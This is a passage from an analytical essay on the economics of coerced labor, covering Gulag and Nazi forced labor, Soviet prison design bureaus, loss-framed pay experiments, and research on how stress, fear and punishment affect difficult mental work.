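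Guards were a growing expense. Gregory's figures imply one guard for every 18 prisoners in 1941 and one for every ten in 1953, though many guards were prisoners themselves. Kruglov complained that other ministries paid much more for hired prisoners than for civilian workers, because small groups scattered among civilians needed so many guards. He wanted to hire prisoners out only in the north and east, where free workers were hard to get. This fits Domar's argument about when bondage is profitable, since free workers were expensive in places like Norilsk.

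Some officials wanted to go further. In 1951 a deputy minister, S. S. Mamulov, proposed moving about 1.8 million prisoners, around 70 percent of the total, from the camps into exile in remote regions. They would have to work on the ministry's projects but live under ordinary labor law, with lower wages. According to Tikhonov's *The End of the Gulag*, Mamulov expected this to save the state 8 billion rubles a year in support for prisoners. That is far more than the subsidy in the 1952 budget and may be the total cost of their upkeep before subtracting what they earned.

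The head of the Gulag objected that the change would disrupt production and require large investments, and the ministry rejected it. But after Stalin died in March 1953, Beria's amnesty released about 1.5 million people within three months. Their mix of offenses was almost identical to that on Mamulov's list. Tikhonov takes the similarity as evidence that the ministry had wanted the reform for years, and finds repeated complaints in its files that the camps cost more than they produced. Still, the officials had not given up on coercion, since Mamulov's exiles could not have left and would have been closer to serfs than to free workers.

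### Foreign workers in Nazi Germany

Germany turned to forced labor because the army had taken millions of its workers. The economic historians Mark Spoerer and Jochen Fleischhacker estimated in 2002 that about 13.5 million foreigners worked in the country during the war, roughly 12 million of them under compulsion. They grouped the workers by whether they could leave and whether they could influence their conditions. Some workers from allied countries could leave and had some say in how they were treated. Most Polish and Soviet civilians could do neither, though they had a fair chance of surviving. Concentration camp prisoners, Jewish forced laborers and many Soviet prisoners of war had little influence even over whether they survived.

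About 8.4 million of the foreign workers were civilians, and about 4.6 million were prisoners of war. Groups that were treated better generally produced more. In wartime surveys from the Rhineland and Westphalia, published by the historian Ulrich Herbert, Soviet civilian men produced 80 to 100 percent as much as German workers. Prisoners of war produced around 50 percent as much in mining and 70 percent in metalworking. Estimates for concentration camp prisoners vary widely. They often produced less than half as much as Germans on construction sites, but they did better on assembly lines, where the work was indoors and the machinery set the pace. The groups also differed in skill and health, so these figures don't isolate the effect of force.

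Firms hired concentration camp prisoners from the SS, the Nazi organization that ran the camps. By late 1942 the usual fee was about 4 marks a day for an unskilled prisoner and 6 for a skilled one, and the prisoners received nothing. If a German worker cost 10 marks a day, an unskilled prisoner would be cheaper per unit of output if he produced more than 40 percent as much, and a skilled one if he produced more than 60 percent. The firm often had to pay for barracks and supervision as well, which raised these thresholds, so prisoners may have been a poor bargain on construction sites.

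But firms often could not hire German workers at any wage. Even a prisoner who produced half as much could help a firm fill a government contract it would otherwise lose, and a firm that kept its contracts could keep its machines and buildings after the war. A prisoner's death was also no financial loss to the firm, which could send an exhausted prisoner back and ask for another.

German employers also tied food to output. Günther Falkenhahn, a mining director in Upper Silesia, developed "performance feeding," which the authorities promoted more widely in 1944. Managers took food from workers who produced less than average and gave it to those who produced more, so the total stayed the same. Suppose ten men each get 2,000 calories, and the manager moves 500 from each of the three weakest to the three strongest. The strongest may produce more, but the weakest will soon be unable to work. The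 employer gains only if he can replace them cheaply, so the method suited employers who lost no money when a worker died.

The Nazi leadership often chose killing over production. Germany captured roughly 3.3 million Soviet soldiers in 1941, and about 2 million of them were dead by February 1942, most from hunger, disease and exposure. That month Werner Mansfeld, a senior labor official, complained that 3.9 million Russians had been available for work and only 1.1 million were left. In 1943 the SS tried to lower death rates in the concentration camps because it wanted more labor for arms production. Yet over two days that November it shot about 42,000 Jewish prisoners in the Lublin district, many of whom worked in its own enterprises. An employer interested only in profit would not have done this, so Nazi forced labor is a poor guide to what such an employer would choose.

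### Prison laboratories

Soviet prisoners also did complicated mental work. The interior ministry put imprisoned scientists and engineers to work in their own fields in prison laboratories and design offices called *sharashkas*. Around 1930 the aircraft designers Nikolai Polikarpov and Dmitry Grigorovich designed the I-5 fighter as prisoners. After the police arrested Andrei Tupolev, the country's best-known aircraft designer, in 1937, he led the development of the Tu-2 bomber in a Moscow prison bureau. Vladimir Petlyakov's team in the same bureau designed the plane that became the Pe-2, of which Soviet factories built more than 11,000.

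Conditions in the sharashkas, the prison research and design bureaus, were much better than in ordinary camps. The prisoners had decent food, real beds and technical books, and success could bring release. Petlyakov went free in 1940 and Tupolev in 1941. Prisoners also risked losing all this and being sent back to the camps. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space program, had worked in the Kolyma goldfields before he joined Tupolev's bureau, so he knew what going back would mean. The writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn worked on speech encryption in a sharashka near Moscow until 1950, when the authorities sent him to a labor camp in Kazakhstan.

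The ministry managed specialists at Norilsk in a similar way on a smaller scale. Its 1939 rules listed transfer to general labor among the punishments for specialists and office staff. F. I. Vintens, a prisoner with an important post in the chemical laboratory, had his sentence shortened twice for modernizing the plant's technology, by half a year and then by a year. In 1942 the engineer A. A. Gayevsky made a proposal that saved 185,100 rubles. He received 100 rubles and the right to eat engineers' meals, and his own account suggests that the meals mattered more to him. But the managers did not always use specialists well. In 1940 only 623 of the 1,200 at Norilsk worked in their own field.

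These cases refute the claim that people can't do difficult mental work under threat. They fit Fenoaltea's account of careful work better, since the ministry relied on large rewards and did not beat designers for each mistake. Even a policeman could also judge the result by checking whether a bomber met its targets for speed and range. An official who wanted a new theory of aerodynamics would have found it much harder to tell whether a prisoner was doing his best.

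The successes of imprisoned engineers also don't show that prison improved their work. The police had arrested people who were already among the best in their fields, and many of them loved the work or wanted to help defend the country. Tupolev designed successful aircraft both before his arrest and after his release. A fair comparison would be with what the same people would have designed in freedom, and would include the engineers whom the state shot or sent to dig before anyone thought of using their skills.

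## Pay framed as a loss in experiments with workers

We can't observe how Tupolev's career would have gone without his arrest, but economists can randomly assign free workers to much milder threats. In one type of experiment, two groups can earn the same bonus for the same result. One group gets the money afterward, while the other receives it in advance, or is told it is already theirs, and loses it if they miss a target. Economists call the second arrangement loss-framed pay.

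### Why losing a bonus might motivate more than earning one

People are loss-averse if they mind losing a sum of money more than they enjoy gaining it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made loss aversion part of their theory of risky choices in 1979. It became one of the best-known ideas in behavioral economics, although several researchers have since challenged the evidence for it.

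Here λ is the weight a person gives to a loss compared with an equal gain. If he has yet to earn a bonus of *b*, it motivates him as much as a gain of *b*. If he already thinks of the bonus as his own, the prospect of losing it motivates him as much as a gain of λ*b*, which is more whenever λ is above 1.

Suppose hard work raises a worker's chance of reaching a target from 0.5 to 0.7, and he would want $30 for the extra effort. An ordinary $100 bonus won't persuade him, because hard work would add only $20 to his expected pay. But if λ is 2, he feels the loss of a $100 bonus as strongly as a gain of $200. Reducing the chance of that loss by 0.2 is worth $40 to him, so he works hard. An ordinary bonus would have to be $150 to get the same effort.

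| | $100 to earn | $100 to keep | $150 to earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Expected pay | $50 | $70 | $105 |
| Burden of hard work | $0 | $30 | $30 |
| Expected disappointment | $0 | $30 | $0 |
| **Worker's position** | **$50** | **$10** | **$75** |

Loss framing seems to save the employer $35, but it leaves the worker only $10 ahead. If he foresees the disappointment and could be $50 ahead in another job, the employer has to add $40 to his salary, for an expected cost of $110. With the ordinary $150 bonus, the employer could cut the salary by $25 and still keep him, for an expected cost of $80. The $30 difference is the worker's disappointment, which benefits no one. As with pain in Chwe's model, an employer can ignore the disappointment only if the worker has poor alternatives or doesn't foresee it.

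### Factory workers and teachers

Much of the interest in loss-framed pay goes back to *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory* (2012), in which the economists Tanjim Hossain and John List report an experiment at a Chinese electronics manufacturer. Some workers learned they would earn a bonus for each week they met a target. Others learned they had provisionally received the bonus and would lose part of it for each week they fell short. Nobody got the money early, so only the wording differed. The experiment lasted 4 weeks for inspectors, who worked alone, and 8 or 16 weeks for production teams.

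Teams produced about 1 percent more when they stood to lose the bonus than when they stood to gain it, and the difference lasted throughout the experiment. The wording of the bonus made little difference to individuals. A 1 percent gain is worthwhile for a factory that only has to reword a letter, but it is small compared with what planters gained by forcing people to work in gangs.

List and three other economists tried larger sums in nine schools in Chicago Heights, Illinois (Fryer, Levitt et al., 2022, *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Framing*). They ranked each student's progress against that of nine similar students at other schools. Teachers could earn $80 for each percentile of their students' average rank, up to $8,000. One group got their whole bonus in June. Another got $4,000 during the school year, about 8 percent of an average salary, and had to return some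 of it if their students did worse than average. A control group got no bonus.

The experiment included 105 math teachers in the first year and 113 in the second. The table shows how much each kind of bonus raised math scores, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores vary. A gain of 0.23 SD would move an average student past about 9 percent of the other students.

| | Bonus to keep | Bonus to earn |
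|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Second year | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Both years | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The first version of the study, *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Loss Aversion* (Fryer, Levitt and colleagues, 2012), put the gain from prepaid bonuses at between 0.20 and 0.40 SD. But when Fryer and colleagues combine the two years, the difference between the bonuses is small enough that it could be due to chance.

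The second year was a poor test because the teachers' union had insisted that every teacher who took part in both years get a bonus in at least one of them, so the control group consisted of newcomers and people who had just had a bonus. But Fryer and colleagues found no strong evidence that this explains why the second year showed no effect, and they can't rule out that the first year's result would fail to replicate.

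Over the experiment's two years, prepaid bonuses also did better than ordinary ones on a state test that carried no bonus. This is some evidence that the result didn't come only from teachers coaching students for the test that determined the bonus. But loss aversion may not be the reason prepaid bonuses did better, because a teacher with $4,000 already in the bank has less cause to doubt that the researchers will pay.

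### Car dealers who sold less

An experiment with car dealers involved the largest sums. In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025) worked with a manufacturer that paid American dealers a monthly bonus for beating their usual sales by 10 percent. Dealers had separate targets for two groups of models. For a dealer with average targets, the car that reached the threshold was worth $22,300 in one group and $12,000 in the other.

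The manufacturer had read about loss framing and planned to prepay everyone, but the researchers persuaded it to run a trial first. For four months in 2017, 140 dealers received the bonus, an average of $37,395, at the start of each month and gave back whatever they failed to earn. Another 154 continued to receive it after each month ended.

The prepaid dealers sold 3.8 percent fewer cars than they otherwise would have. This estimate is imprecise, and a difference that large would appear by chance about 8 percent of the time. But the data rule out an increase of more than about half a percent at the usual level of confidence. By prepaying, the manufacturer was also in effect making interest-free loans to its dealers.

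The fall came from the models with the smaller bonus, whose sales dropped by about 15 percent. Average sales of the other models hardly changed, but fewer dealers finished the month just short of the larger bonus. Pierce and colleagues think that dealers neglected the smaller bonus to protect the larger one. In the few cases where a dealer had no chance of reaching the larger target, prepayment seemed to help sales of the neglected models, which fits this explanation.

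A simple example shows how loss aversion can reduce output. A car dealer can sell ten cars of each of two types, or nine of one and twelve of the other. If each car earns him one unit, he prefers the second plan, which brings in 21 instead of 20. Now suppose he has a target of ten for each type and has been prepaid for both. If he feels each car short of a target as an additional loss of 2, the second plan is worth only 19 to him, so he chooses the first plan, which sells fewer cars.

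The same thing can happen with a single product. Suppose a dealer always sells ten cars with one sales method, while with another he is equally likely to sell any number from seven to fourteen, or 10.5 on average. If his target is ten, the riskier method falls short by 0.75 cars on average. He counts this shortfall as a loss of 1.5 and subtracts it from the 10.5, so he values the riskier method at 9 and chooses the one that always sells ten.

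Pierce and colleagues' model multiplies each plan's expected shortfall by the extra weight on losses and subtracts the result from the plan's value. Loss framing therefore favors plans with a smaller expected shortfall. This cannot lower output if people can reduce the shortfall only by working harder, but a dealer can also reduce it by taking fewer risks, pushing one car model at the expense of another, or moving a sale into a different month.

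### Why laboratory results are larger

In 2022 the economists Paul Ferraro and J. Dustin Tracy combined 26 experiments that randomly assigned workers to bonuses or equivalent penalties. They sorted the experiments into those run in laboratories, those run in ordinary workplaces and schools, and those with features of both.

| Setting | Average effect on performance (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
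|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.56 |
| In between | 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.43 |
| Field | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 |
| **All experiments** | **0.16** | **0.05 to 0.27** |

Pierce and colleagues think the gap arises partly because laboratory tasks are simpler. A student moving sliders on a screen can do little to avoid a loss except work harder, whereas a car dealer has many other options.

Ferraro and Tracy put more weight on small samples and selective publication. The typical laboratory study had 114 participants. If it split them into two equal groups, the difference between the groups had to be about 0.37 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.1 SD and journals publish only significant results, they will publish only studies in which chance made the effect look almost four times as large. When they used a standard method to adjust for missing studies, the laboratory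 average fell from 0.33 to 0.02 SD, the same as in the field. Such adjustments are rough, because small studies can also differ from large ones for reasons other than selective publication.

They then ran a larger laboratory experiment, in which 268 students counted the ones in grids of zeros and ones. In one round, students earned 25 cents for each correct grid. In the other, they started with $25 in cash and gave back 25 cents for each grid short of 100. They could also take short paid breaks instead of working.

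On average, students completed 30.2 grids when they stood to lose money and 29.3 when they stood to gain it. This difference of 3 percent, or 0.12 standard deviations, is much smaller than the average effect in earlier laboratory studies. The result supports the view that those studies exaggerated the effect, though it doesn't rule out a small one.

Other attempts to reproduce the effect failed. The economist Jonathan de Quidt and colleagues tested whether penalties work better when people don't know the target in advance, as some earlier studies seemed to suggest. They found no clear difference between bonuses and penalties, whether or not they announced the target.

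### Whether workers accept such contracts

In *Your Loss Is My Gain* (2014), de Quidt tested whether penalties deter people from taking a job by offering online work with either a bonus or an equivalent penalty. Surprisingly, people were 25 percent more likely to accept the penalty contract. He found no sign that the penalty contract attracted better or worse workers, and those who took it performed 0.2 standard deviations better.

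Alex Imas, Sally Sadoff and Anya Samek got a similar result in 2016 with students who worked for a T-shirt. On average, students offered up to $2.54 to work under a contract that would take the shirt away if they failed, but $1.76 for one that would award it if they succeeded. One explanation is that people who know they tend to slack off value the threat because it makes them work. In *Toward an Understanding of the Welfare Effects of Nudges* (2019), Bulte, List and Van Soest report that 1,000 workers in Uganda produced more under loss-framed pay. They estimated that the welfare costs were modest, and suggest the same explanation for this.

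Neither de Quidt nor Imas and colleagues let people choose directly between the two contracts after trying both. Participants may have been curious about an unfamiliar arrangement, and a few people who strongly prefer the penalty can raise the average price even if most prefer the ordinary bonus. Ferraro and Tracy had their students work under both contracts and then choose one for another round. Two-thirds chose the ordinary bonus, 22 percent chose the penalty, and the rest had no preference.

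The students who chose the penalty had completed about 3.5 more grids under it than under the ordinary bonus, while the other students' output had hardly changed. But those who chose the penalty had been slower than the others under the bonus, so the penalty only brought them up to the general level. An employer who offered only penalties would put off most applicants and gain no advantage in output over one who paid bonuses.

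Evidence from real jobs is mixed on whether workers accept pay framed as a loss. About 90 percent of the eligible teachers in Chicago Heights joined the experiment, but they signed up before they knew which kind of bonus, if any, they would get. Only 24 percent of the car dealers agreed to a trial of prepayment, although many of the others seem to have objected mainly to the extra accounting. Sadoff and another economist, Andy Brownback, found that community college instructors in Indiana at first preferred ordinary bonuses but were almost indifferent between the two after a semester with prepaid ones.

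A penalty may also drive away workers who had accepted it. In a study of factory workers whose contracts included both bonuses and penalties, people were more likely to quit after a penalty. However, the researchers did not assign the penalties at random, and workers already thinking of leaving may have done worse work.

### Cheating, theft and neglected work

A worker can also try to avoid a loss by lying about his results. *Cheating and Loss Aversion* (2016) describes an experiment in which 600 people searched grids for pairs of numbers. Some received their pay in advance and had to return what they hadn't earned, while the rest were paid afterward. The timing of pay made no difference to performance when the experimenters checked the answers. When participants reported their own scores, both groups exaggerated, but those paid in advance did so far more.

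*Loss-Framed Incentives and Employee (Mis-)Behavior* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants worked on a task and had a chance to steal. Those who faced a penalty did not perform significantly better than those who could earn a reward, but they stole more. Slightly fewer of them volunteered to help the experimenter, though that difference could be due to chance. An employer who measured only performance on the main task would have missed the theft.

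Some of these problems come from paying for measured results in general. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013) introduced an ordinary bonus for output in Chinese factories. Workers who had been on a flat wage produced much more, but the quality of their work fell sharply. Holmström and Milgrom's model of the berry picker predicts this even without loss aversion. Loss framing can make the problem worse because it strengthens workers' motive to protect whatever the employer measures.

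### From lost bonuses to coercion

The experiments keep the payments the same and change only whether workers see the difference between success and failure as a gain or a loss. A worker who loses a prepaid bonus ends up with as much money as a colleague who never earned one. Nobody has injured him, and he can look for another job. Even if people reliably worked harder to keep money than to earn it, this would not show that they work best when someone hurts them.

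Taking back a bonus also doesn't get around limited liability the way pain does, because the employer recovers only money he gave the worker. Loss-framed pay is closer to the back pay that the Strutts withheld than to whipping.

In the first example, the worker tries hard because he wants to keep the $100. He feels the disappointment only in the three cases out of ten in which he fails anyway, so, as with threats of pain, the distress itself doesn't produce the effort.

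For the same reasons, the weak results in the field don't show that severe punishment failed to get more work out of slaves or prisoners. A dealer with $22,300 already at stake on one car may have little more effort to give, whereas planters made people do work they would otherwise have refused. To isolate the effect of suffering, an experimenter would have to hurt some workers and not others while giving both groups equally strong reasons to succeed, and no ethics committee would approve that.

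The findings about cheating are easier to apply to coerced labor, because people who face a heavier penalty have more reason to hide a failure. Prisoners who reported timber they had never cut were protecting their bread ration, whereas the participants who inflated their scores stood to lose only a small payment.

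## How fear, stress and punishment affect difficult mental work

Yerkes and Dodson (1908), in *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, trained 40 mice to choose a white box over a black one. A mouse that started to enter the black box got an electric shock. Each mouse had ten tries every morning until it had made no mistakes for three days in a row.

Yerkes and Dodson varied the strength of the shock, and changed the lighting to make the boxes easier or harder to tell apart.

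| Telling the boxes apart | Shock strengths tried (units) | Mice per strength | Fastest learning at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Five, from 135 to 420 | 4 | 420 |
| Medium | Three, from about 125 to 500 | 4 | About 300 |
| Hard | Four, from 135 to 420 | 2 | 195 |

Yerkes and Dodson expected mice to learn faster with stronger shocks, up to the point of injury, but this happened only when the choice was easy. Mice under strong shocks chose as quickly as the others but less carefully, much as Fenoaltea would have predicted. At medium difficulty, though, mice made fewer mistakes while learning under the strongest shock than under the weakest.

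### From forty mice to a general law

Many textbooks present this result as the Yerkes–Dodson law and draw it as a single upside-down U, in which performance rises with stress and then falls. The experiment is a weak basis for that law. Yerkes and Dodson measured how fast mice learned to avoid a shock, not how stressed they were or how well they did something they already knew. They tested only two to four mice at each shock strength, so one slow learner could easily have changed the result. Nieuwenhuis (2024), in *Arousal and performance*, adds that the curve for the hard choice became a straight line in a reanalysis that used a different measure of learning speed.

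The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed the single curve in 1955. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* (Diamond, Campbell and colleagues, 2007) describes how later psychologists gave Hebb's curve the older name and forgot about the easy task. The original claim, that the best level of pressure depends on difficulty, has more support. In the 1950s, an experimenter held rats under water until they found the way out. The rats learned fastest under the most pressure when the signals were easy to tell apart, and under moderate pressure when the signals were hard to tell apart.

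Hebb's curve is also hard to refute. The Learning Scientists' *Yerkes-Dodson* points out that if stress only does harm in a study, a defender can say that nobody's stress was low enough for more to help. If stress has no effect, the defender can say that everyone was near the top of the curve. Rauh and Seccia (2010), in *Agency and Anxiety*, cite a review of 52 studies of stress and performance. Performance fell steadily with stress in 46 percent of the studies and rose in 13 percent, and only 4 percent supported the curve. But most of the 52 studies had tested only for a straight-line relationship.

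The best evidence for the curve in people is recent. Nieuwenhuis describes an experiment in which each participant made about 3,500 judgments about faint sights and sounds. Participants did best when their pupils, which widen with arousal, were medium-sized. But their alertness varied naturally over a few hours, and nobody threatened them.

### What stress does to thinking

Difficult mental work usually requires working memory, the ability to keep several things in mind while using them. Working memory depends heavily on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. According to *NMDAR Neurotransmission Needed for Persistent Neuronal Firing*, part of this area needs moderate amounts of the brain chemicals noradrenaline and dopamine, but large amounts quickly stop it from working properly. Even mild stress can release that much if an animal cannot control it. *Loss of Prefrontal Cortical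 Higher Cognition with Uncontrollable Stress* reports that stress an animal could control did not release dopamine there.

In the noisy version of Chwe's example, the employer hurts an obedient worker four times in ten. The worker can do little to prevent this, so the threat may impair the thinking the job requires. The harm can also last. *Scientific Rationale for the Treatment of Cognitive Deficits from Long COVID* describes how prefrontal nerve cells lose connections under prolonged uncontrollable stress, a loss that accompanies worse working memory.

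In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed a different explanation, that strong emotion narrows attention. Narrower attention helps with a task that depends on one signal, because people ignore everything else, but hurts when they have to take many things into account.

*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined the results of 51 experiments, which had 2,486 participants in total. Researchers commonly induce stress by having people give a speech and do arithmetic in front of unresponsive judges, or hold a hand in ice water. The table gives the average effects.

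| Ability | Effect of stress (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.06 |
| Switching between rules | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 |
| Ignoring distractions | −0.21 | −0.38 to −0.04 |
| Holding back an automatic response | +0.30 | 0.02 to 0.57 |

These effects are small. A loss of 0.20 SD would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. But stress lowered working memory by 0.30 SD when people had a lot to keep in mind, and by a negligible 0.05 SD when they didn't. This resembles the finding with mice. More severe stress also did more harm.

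The effect of stress on switching between rules is uncertain, because only six of the experiments tested it and *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* reports a brief improvement instead. In a commentary with the same title as the review, Dang (2017) argued that Shields and colleagues had miscategorized several tests, which would affect the last two rows. Shields (2017) replied in *Response* that the categories followed earlier research. Working memory suffered no more in experiments where stress raised the hormone cortisol more, so cortisol explains less than its reputation suggests.

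Psychologists have also thought that stress makes people fall back on habit. In two well-known experiments from 2009 and 2010, stressed people kept choosing a food they had just eaten their fill of, while unstressed people switched. Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023), in *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, repeated both experiments with 175 people. Neither the stressed nor the unstressed participants switched, so the test was inconclusive. Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, trained 129 people to press particular keys to win money or avoid losing it, then changed the task so that the trained response was often wrong. Stress did not make the old habit harder to override. Stress may weaken working memory and leave habits intact, but the evidence that it strengthens habits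 is now doubtful.

### Working under threat of a shock

Some experiments come closer to a threat of punishment by warning people that they may get an electric shock. *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition* describes a design in which periods of threat alternate with periods of safety. Participants see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter one, two or three steps earlier. The task gets harder as the number of steps increases. The experimenters also measure how strongly participants startle at a sudden stimulus, to check that the threat makes them anxious.

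*The impact of threat of shock-induced anxiety on memory encoding and retrieval* reports that the threat of shock consistently makes people worse at this task, but that it is unclear whether the result applies to other memory tests. *The impact of anxiety upon cognition* reports that anxiety does not impair people's ability to repeat a string of digits. *Induced-anxiety differentially disrupts working memory in generalized anxiety disorder* cites experiments in which the threat impaired healthy people's performance on easier versions of the task but not on harder ones, which may be because a demanding task leaves no room for worry. Shields and colleagues found the opposite pattern, so we can't conclude that fear always does more harm as work gets harder.

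The shocks in these experiments generally don't depend on how well people perform, so participants feel anxious but have no extra reason to try. An employer's threat creates both the anxiety and a reason to try, and the reason to try may help performance more than the anxiety hurts it.

### Very large stakes

Large rewards can also make people anxious. *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2009), by Dan Ariely and colleagues, reports an experiment in rural India in which people played six games that tested memory, creativity and coordination. The top prize for a single game was about what a person there spent in a month. People who could win that much did worse overall than those playing for a tenth or a hundredth of it.

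Ariely and colleagues also had American students do two tasks for either a moderate bonus or one ten times larger. With the larger bonus, the students got better at pressing two keys in alternation as fast as they could, but worse at finding numbers that added up to ten. This is close to Fenoaltea's distinction between effort and care, though the students were threatened only with missing a large prize.

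A larger study, published by Benjamin Enke and colleagues in 2023, did not find the same collapse. The researchers offered students in Kenya more than a month's income for correct answers to reasoning problems. The students spent about 40 percent longer on the problems but did only slightly better, if at all. Very high stakes may therefore make little difference on difficult problems more often than they do harm.

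Professionals sometimes fail under pressure too. Rauh and Seccia cite evidence that soccer players miss more penalty kicks in the World Cup than in less important tournaments, and more often at home than away. They also cite a finding that the team kicking first in a penalty shoot-out wins about 60 percent of the time, supposedly because the other team has to catch up. But in 2012, Martin Kocher and colleagues found no reliable advantage to kicking first in a larger set of shoot-outs.

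### Abusive supervisors

Organizational psychologists study "abusive supervision", a form of punishment that is common in ordinary jobs. Bennett Tepper introduced the term in 2000 for sustained hostility from a boss, such as ridicule and angry outbursts, but not physical violence. Researchers usually ask employees how often their boss does these things. Employees who report more abuse tend to perform worse, help colleagues less and break more rules.

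Part of this link may arise because poor work and rule-breaking lead supervisors to become more abusive. Tepper and two colleagues found in 2011 that supervisors were more abusive toward subordinates whose work they considered poor. Huiwen Lian and colleagues followed employees over time and reported in 2014 that those who broke the organization's rules experienced more abuse later.

Experiments can show whether hostility causes worse work, but they can only test mild hostility. In 2015, Arieh Riskin and colleagues had 24 Israeli hospital teams treat a simulated sick newborn. A visiting expert made rude remarks about Israeli medicine to some teams and neutral remarks to the rest. The teams that heard the rude remarks made worse diagnoses and carried out procedures less well. The remarks did not depend on how the teams performed, so they gave nobody a reason to work harder. An employer who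 shouts only at people who make mistakes might get a different result.

### What punishment fails to teach

A mouse that learns which of two boxes to avoid also knows which one to enter. Most difficult work has many more wrong answers than right ones. If a fault could be in any one of a hundred lines of code, punishing a programmer for changing the wrong line rules out that line and leaves 99. He would learn much more from someone who explained the fault, or from a reward for getting closer. An employer could make the punishment milder as the programmer got closer, but would then have to judge partial progress as carefully as if he were paying for it.

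Stress may make punishment even less effective for teaching. Zwosta and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which stressed people learned less from punishment and reward had a stronger effect on their behavior.

Punishment also gives people a reason not to try anything new. Suppose an engineer can use a familiar design that is certain to save his employer 5, or a new one with a 30 percent chance of saving 20. The new design saves 6 on average. But if the employer inflicts a pain of 10 for every failure, trying the new design brings the engineer an average pain of 7. He will stay with the familiar design unless success brings him a reward worth more than 23, which is more than the new design could save.

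Workers who have made a mistake can try to hide it. Suppose a worker receives a punishment of 10 if he admits a mistake, and 20 if he hides it and the supervisor finds out, which happens four times in ten. Hiding it also takes effort that is as bad for him as a punishment of 3. On average, hiding is then as bad as a punishment of 11, so he admits the mistake. If the employer doubles both punishments, admitting brings 20 and hiding is only as bad as 19, so he hides it. The employer then finds out about fewer mistakes and may think the harsher policy is working.

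In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in hospitals and was surprised to find higher recorded rates on wards with better leadership. This was probably because nurses on the other wards were afraid to report mistakes.

In 2011, Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee compared three- and four-year-olds at two West African schools, one of which used corporal punishment. The experimenters left each child alone with a toy the child had been told not to look at, and most children looked. Of the children who looked, nearly all at the school with corporal punishment lied about it, compared with just over half at the other school, and their lies were more convincing. Parents had chosen the schools, so the children may have differed in other ways.

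People can also avoid thinking about the danger. Rauh and Seccia cite a model of public health campaigns in which a moderately frightening message gets people's attention but a terrifying one leads them to ignore it.

### Good work done in fear

Some stress can help. Rauh and Seccia cite a study of 102 small businesses after a 1972 hurricane, in which owners who felt moderately stressed recovered best. In another study, employees at a cereal manufacturer were most creative under moderate time pressure, but only if they were open to new experiences and had support for their ideas.

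How people view the stress also seems to affect their performance. *The Effects of Challenge and Threat States on Performance Outcomes* (Hase, Nietschke and colleagues, 2025) combined 62 studies with 7,418 participants. People did better when they felt able to meet the demands on them than when they felt overwhelmed, although the difference was small. Skill may explain part of the difference, since skilled people have good reason to feel confident. A coerced worker who can neither quit nor get help is more likely to feel overwhelmed.

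Even so, people have done outstanding mental work in terrible circumstances, as the aircraft designers in Soviet prison bureaus did. Dmitri Shostakovich wrote his Fifth Symphony in 1937, after the Communist Party's newspaper had denounced his music and while the police were arresting people he knew. The French mathematician Jean Leray invented some of the central tools of modern topology while he was a prisoner of war in Austria.

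Leray also hid his expertise in the mathematics of fluids, which is useful for designing aircraft, because he feared the Germans would make him work for them. He chose topology partly because it had no military use. His captors therefore got nothing from one of the best applied mathematicians in Europe, even though fear had not made him any less able to think.

We remember these people because they succeeded, so we can't learn from them how often fear ruins such work. But their cases show that a frightened person can do better than the average losses in the laboratory suggest.

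### An employer who stops in time

If too much pressure reduces output, a profit-seeking employer has reason to limit it. Rauh and Seccia model this formally. A worker gets a fixed sum plus a share β of the value he produces, which depends on both effort and luck. A larger share gives him more to gain from working, but it also makes his income less predictable and makes him more anxious. At first, anxiety makes him alert and effort comes more easily. Beyond a certain point, worry takes up so much of his attention that effort becomes harder.

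Rauh and Seccia measure anxiety as *s* = βσ, where σ is how much luck affects output. The worker's best choice of effort is β/φ, where φ is how burdensome effort feels at that level of anxiety. In one of their examples, φ = 1/(1 + 2*s* − *s*²). The table uses this formula with σ = 2 and a worker who slightly dislikes risk. The employer sets the fixed sum so that the worker is just willing to accept.

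| Worker's share (β) | Effort | Private profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.63 | 1.22 | 0.75 |
| 0.77 | 1.32 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Effort peaks at a share of about 0.77, but the employer stops at about 0.63 because he has to compensate the worker for the extra exertion and risk. He never goes past the peak, because he would then be paying for more anxiety and getting less work. This may be why researchers find harmful incentives more often in experiments, where they set the stakes themselves, than in businesses. The employer also doesn't want to remove uncertainty completely, because a little anxiety helps.

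Rauh and Seccia's worker is free to refuse. An employer who could impose any terms would not have to compensate him, and would go on to 0.77. The profit column also shows total surplus, because the free worker is left exactly as well off as if he had refused. The move to 0.77 would therefore lower total surplus from 0.75 to 0.69, even as effort rose. Going beyond 0.77 would reduce even this employer's profit. The model therefore predicts that an employer who cares only about profit will cause some suffering, but not the most he can.

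Real employers may not know where the peak is, and it differs between workers. In a set of experiments that Rauh and Seccia cite, 87 percent of people acting as employers chose incentives that made others do worse on questions from an IQ test. In another, employers who could fine workers for slacking got less effort than those who relied on trust, but made more profit.

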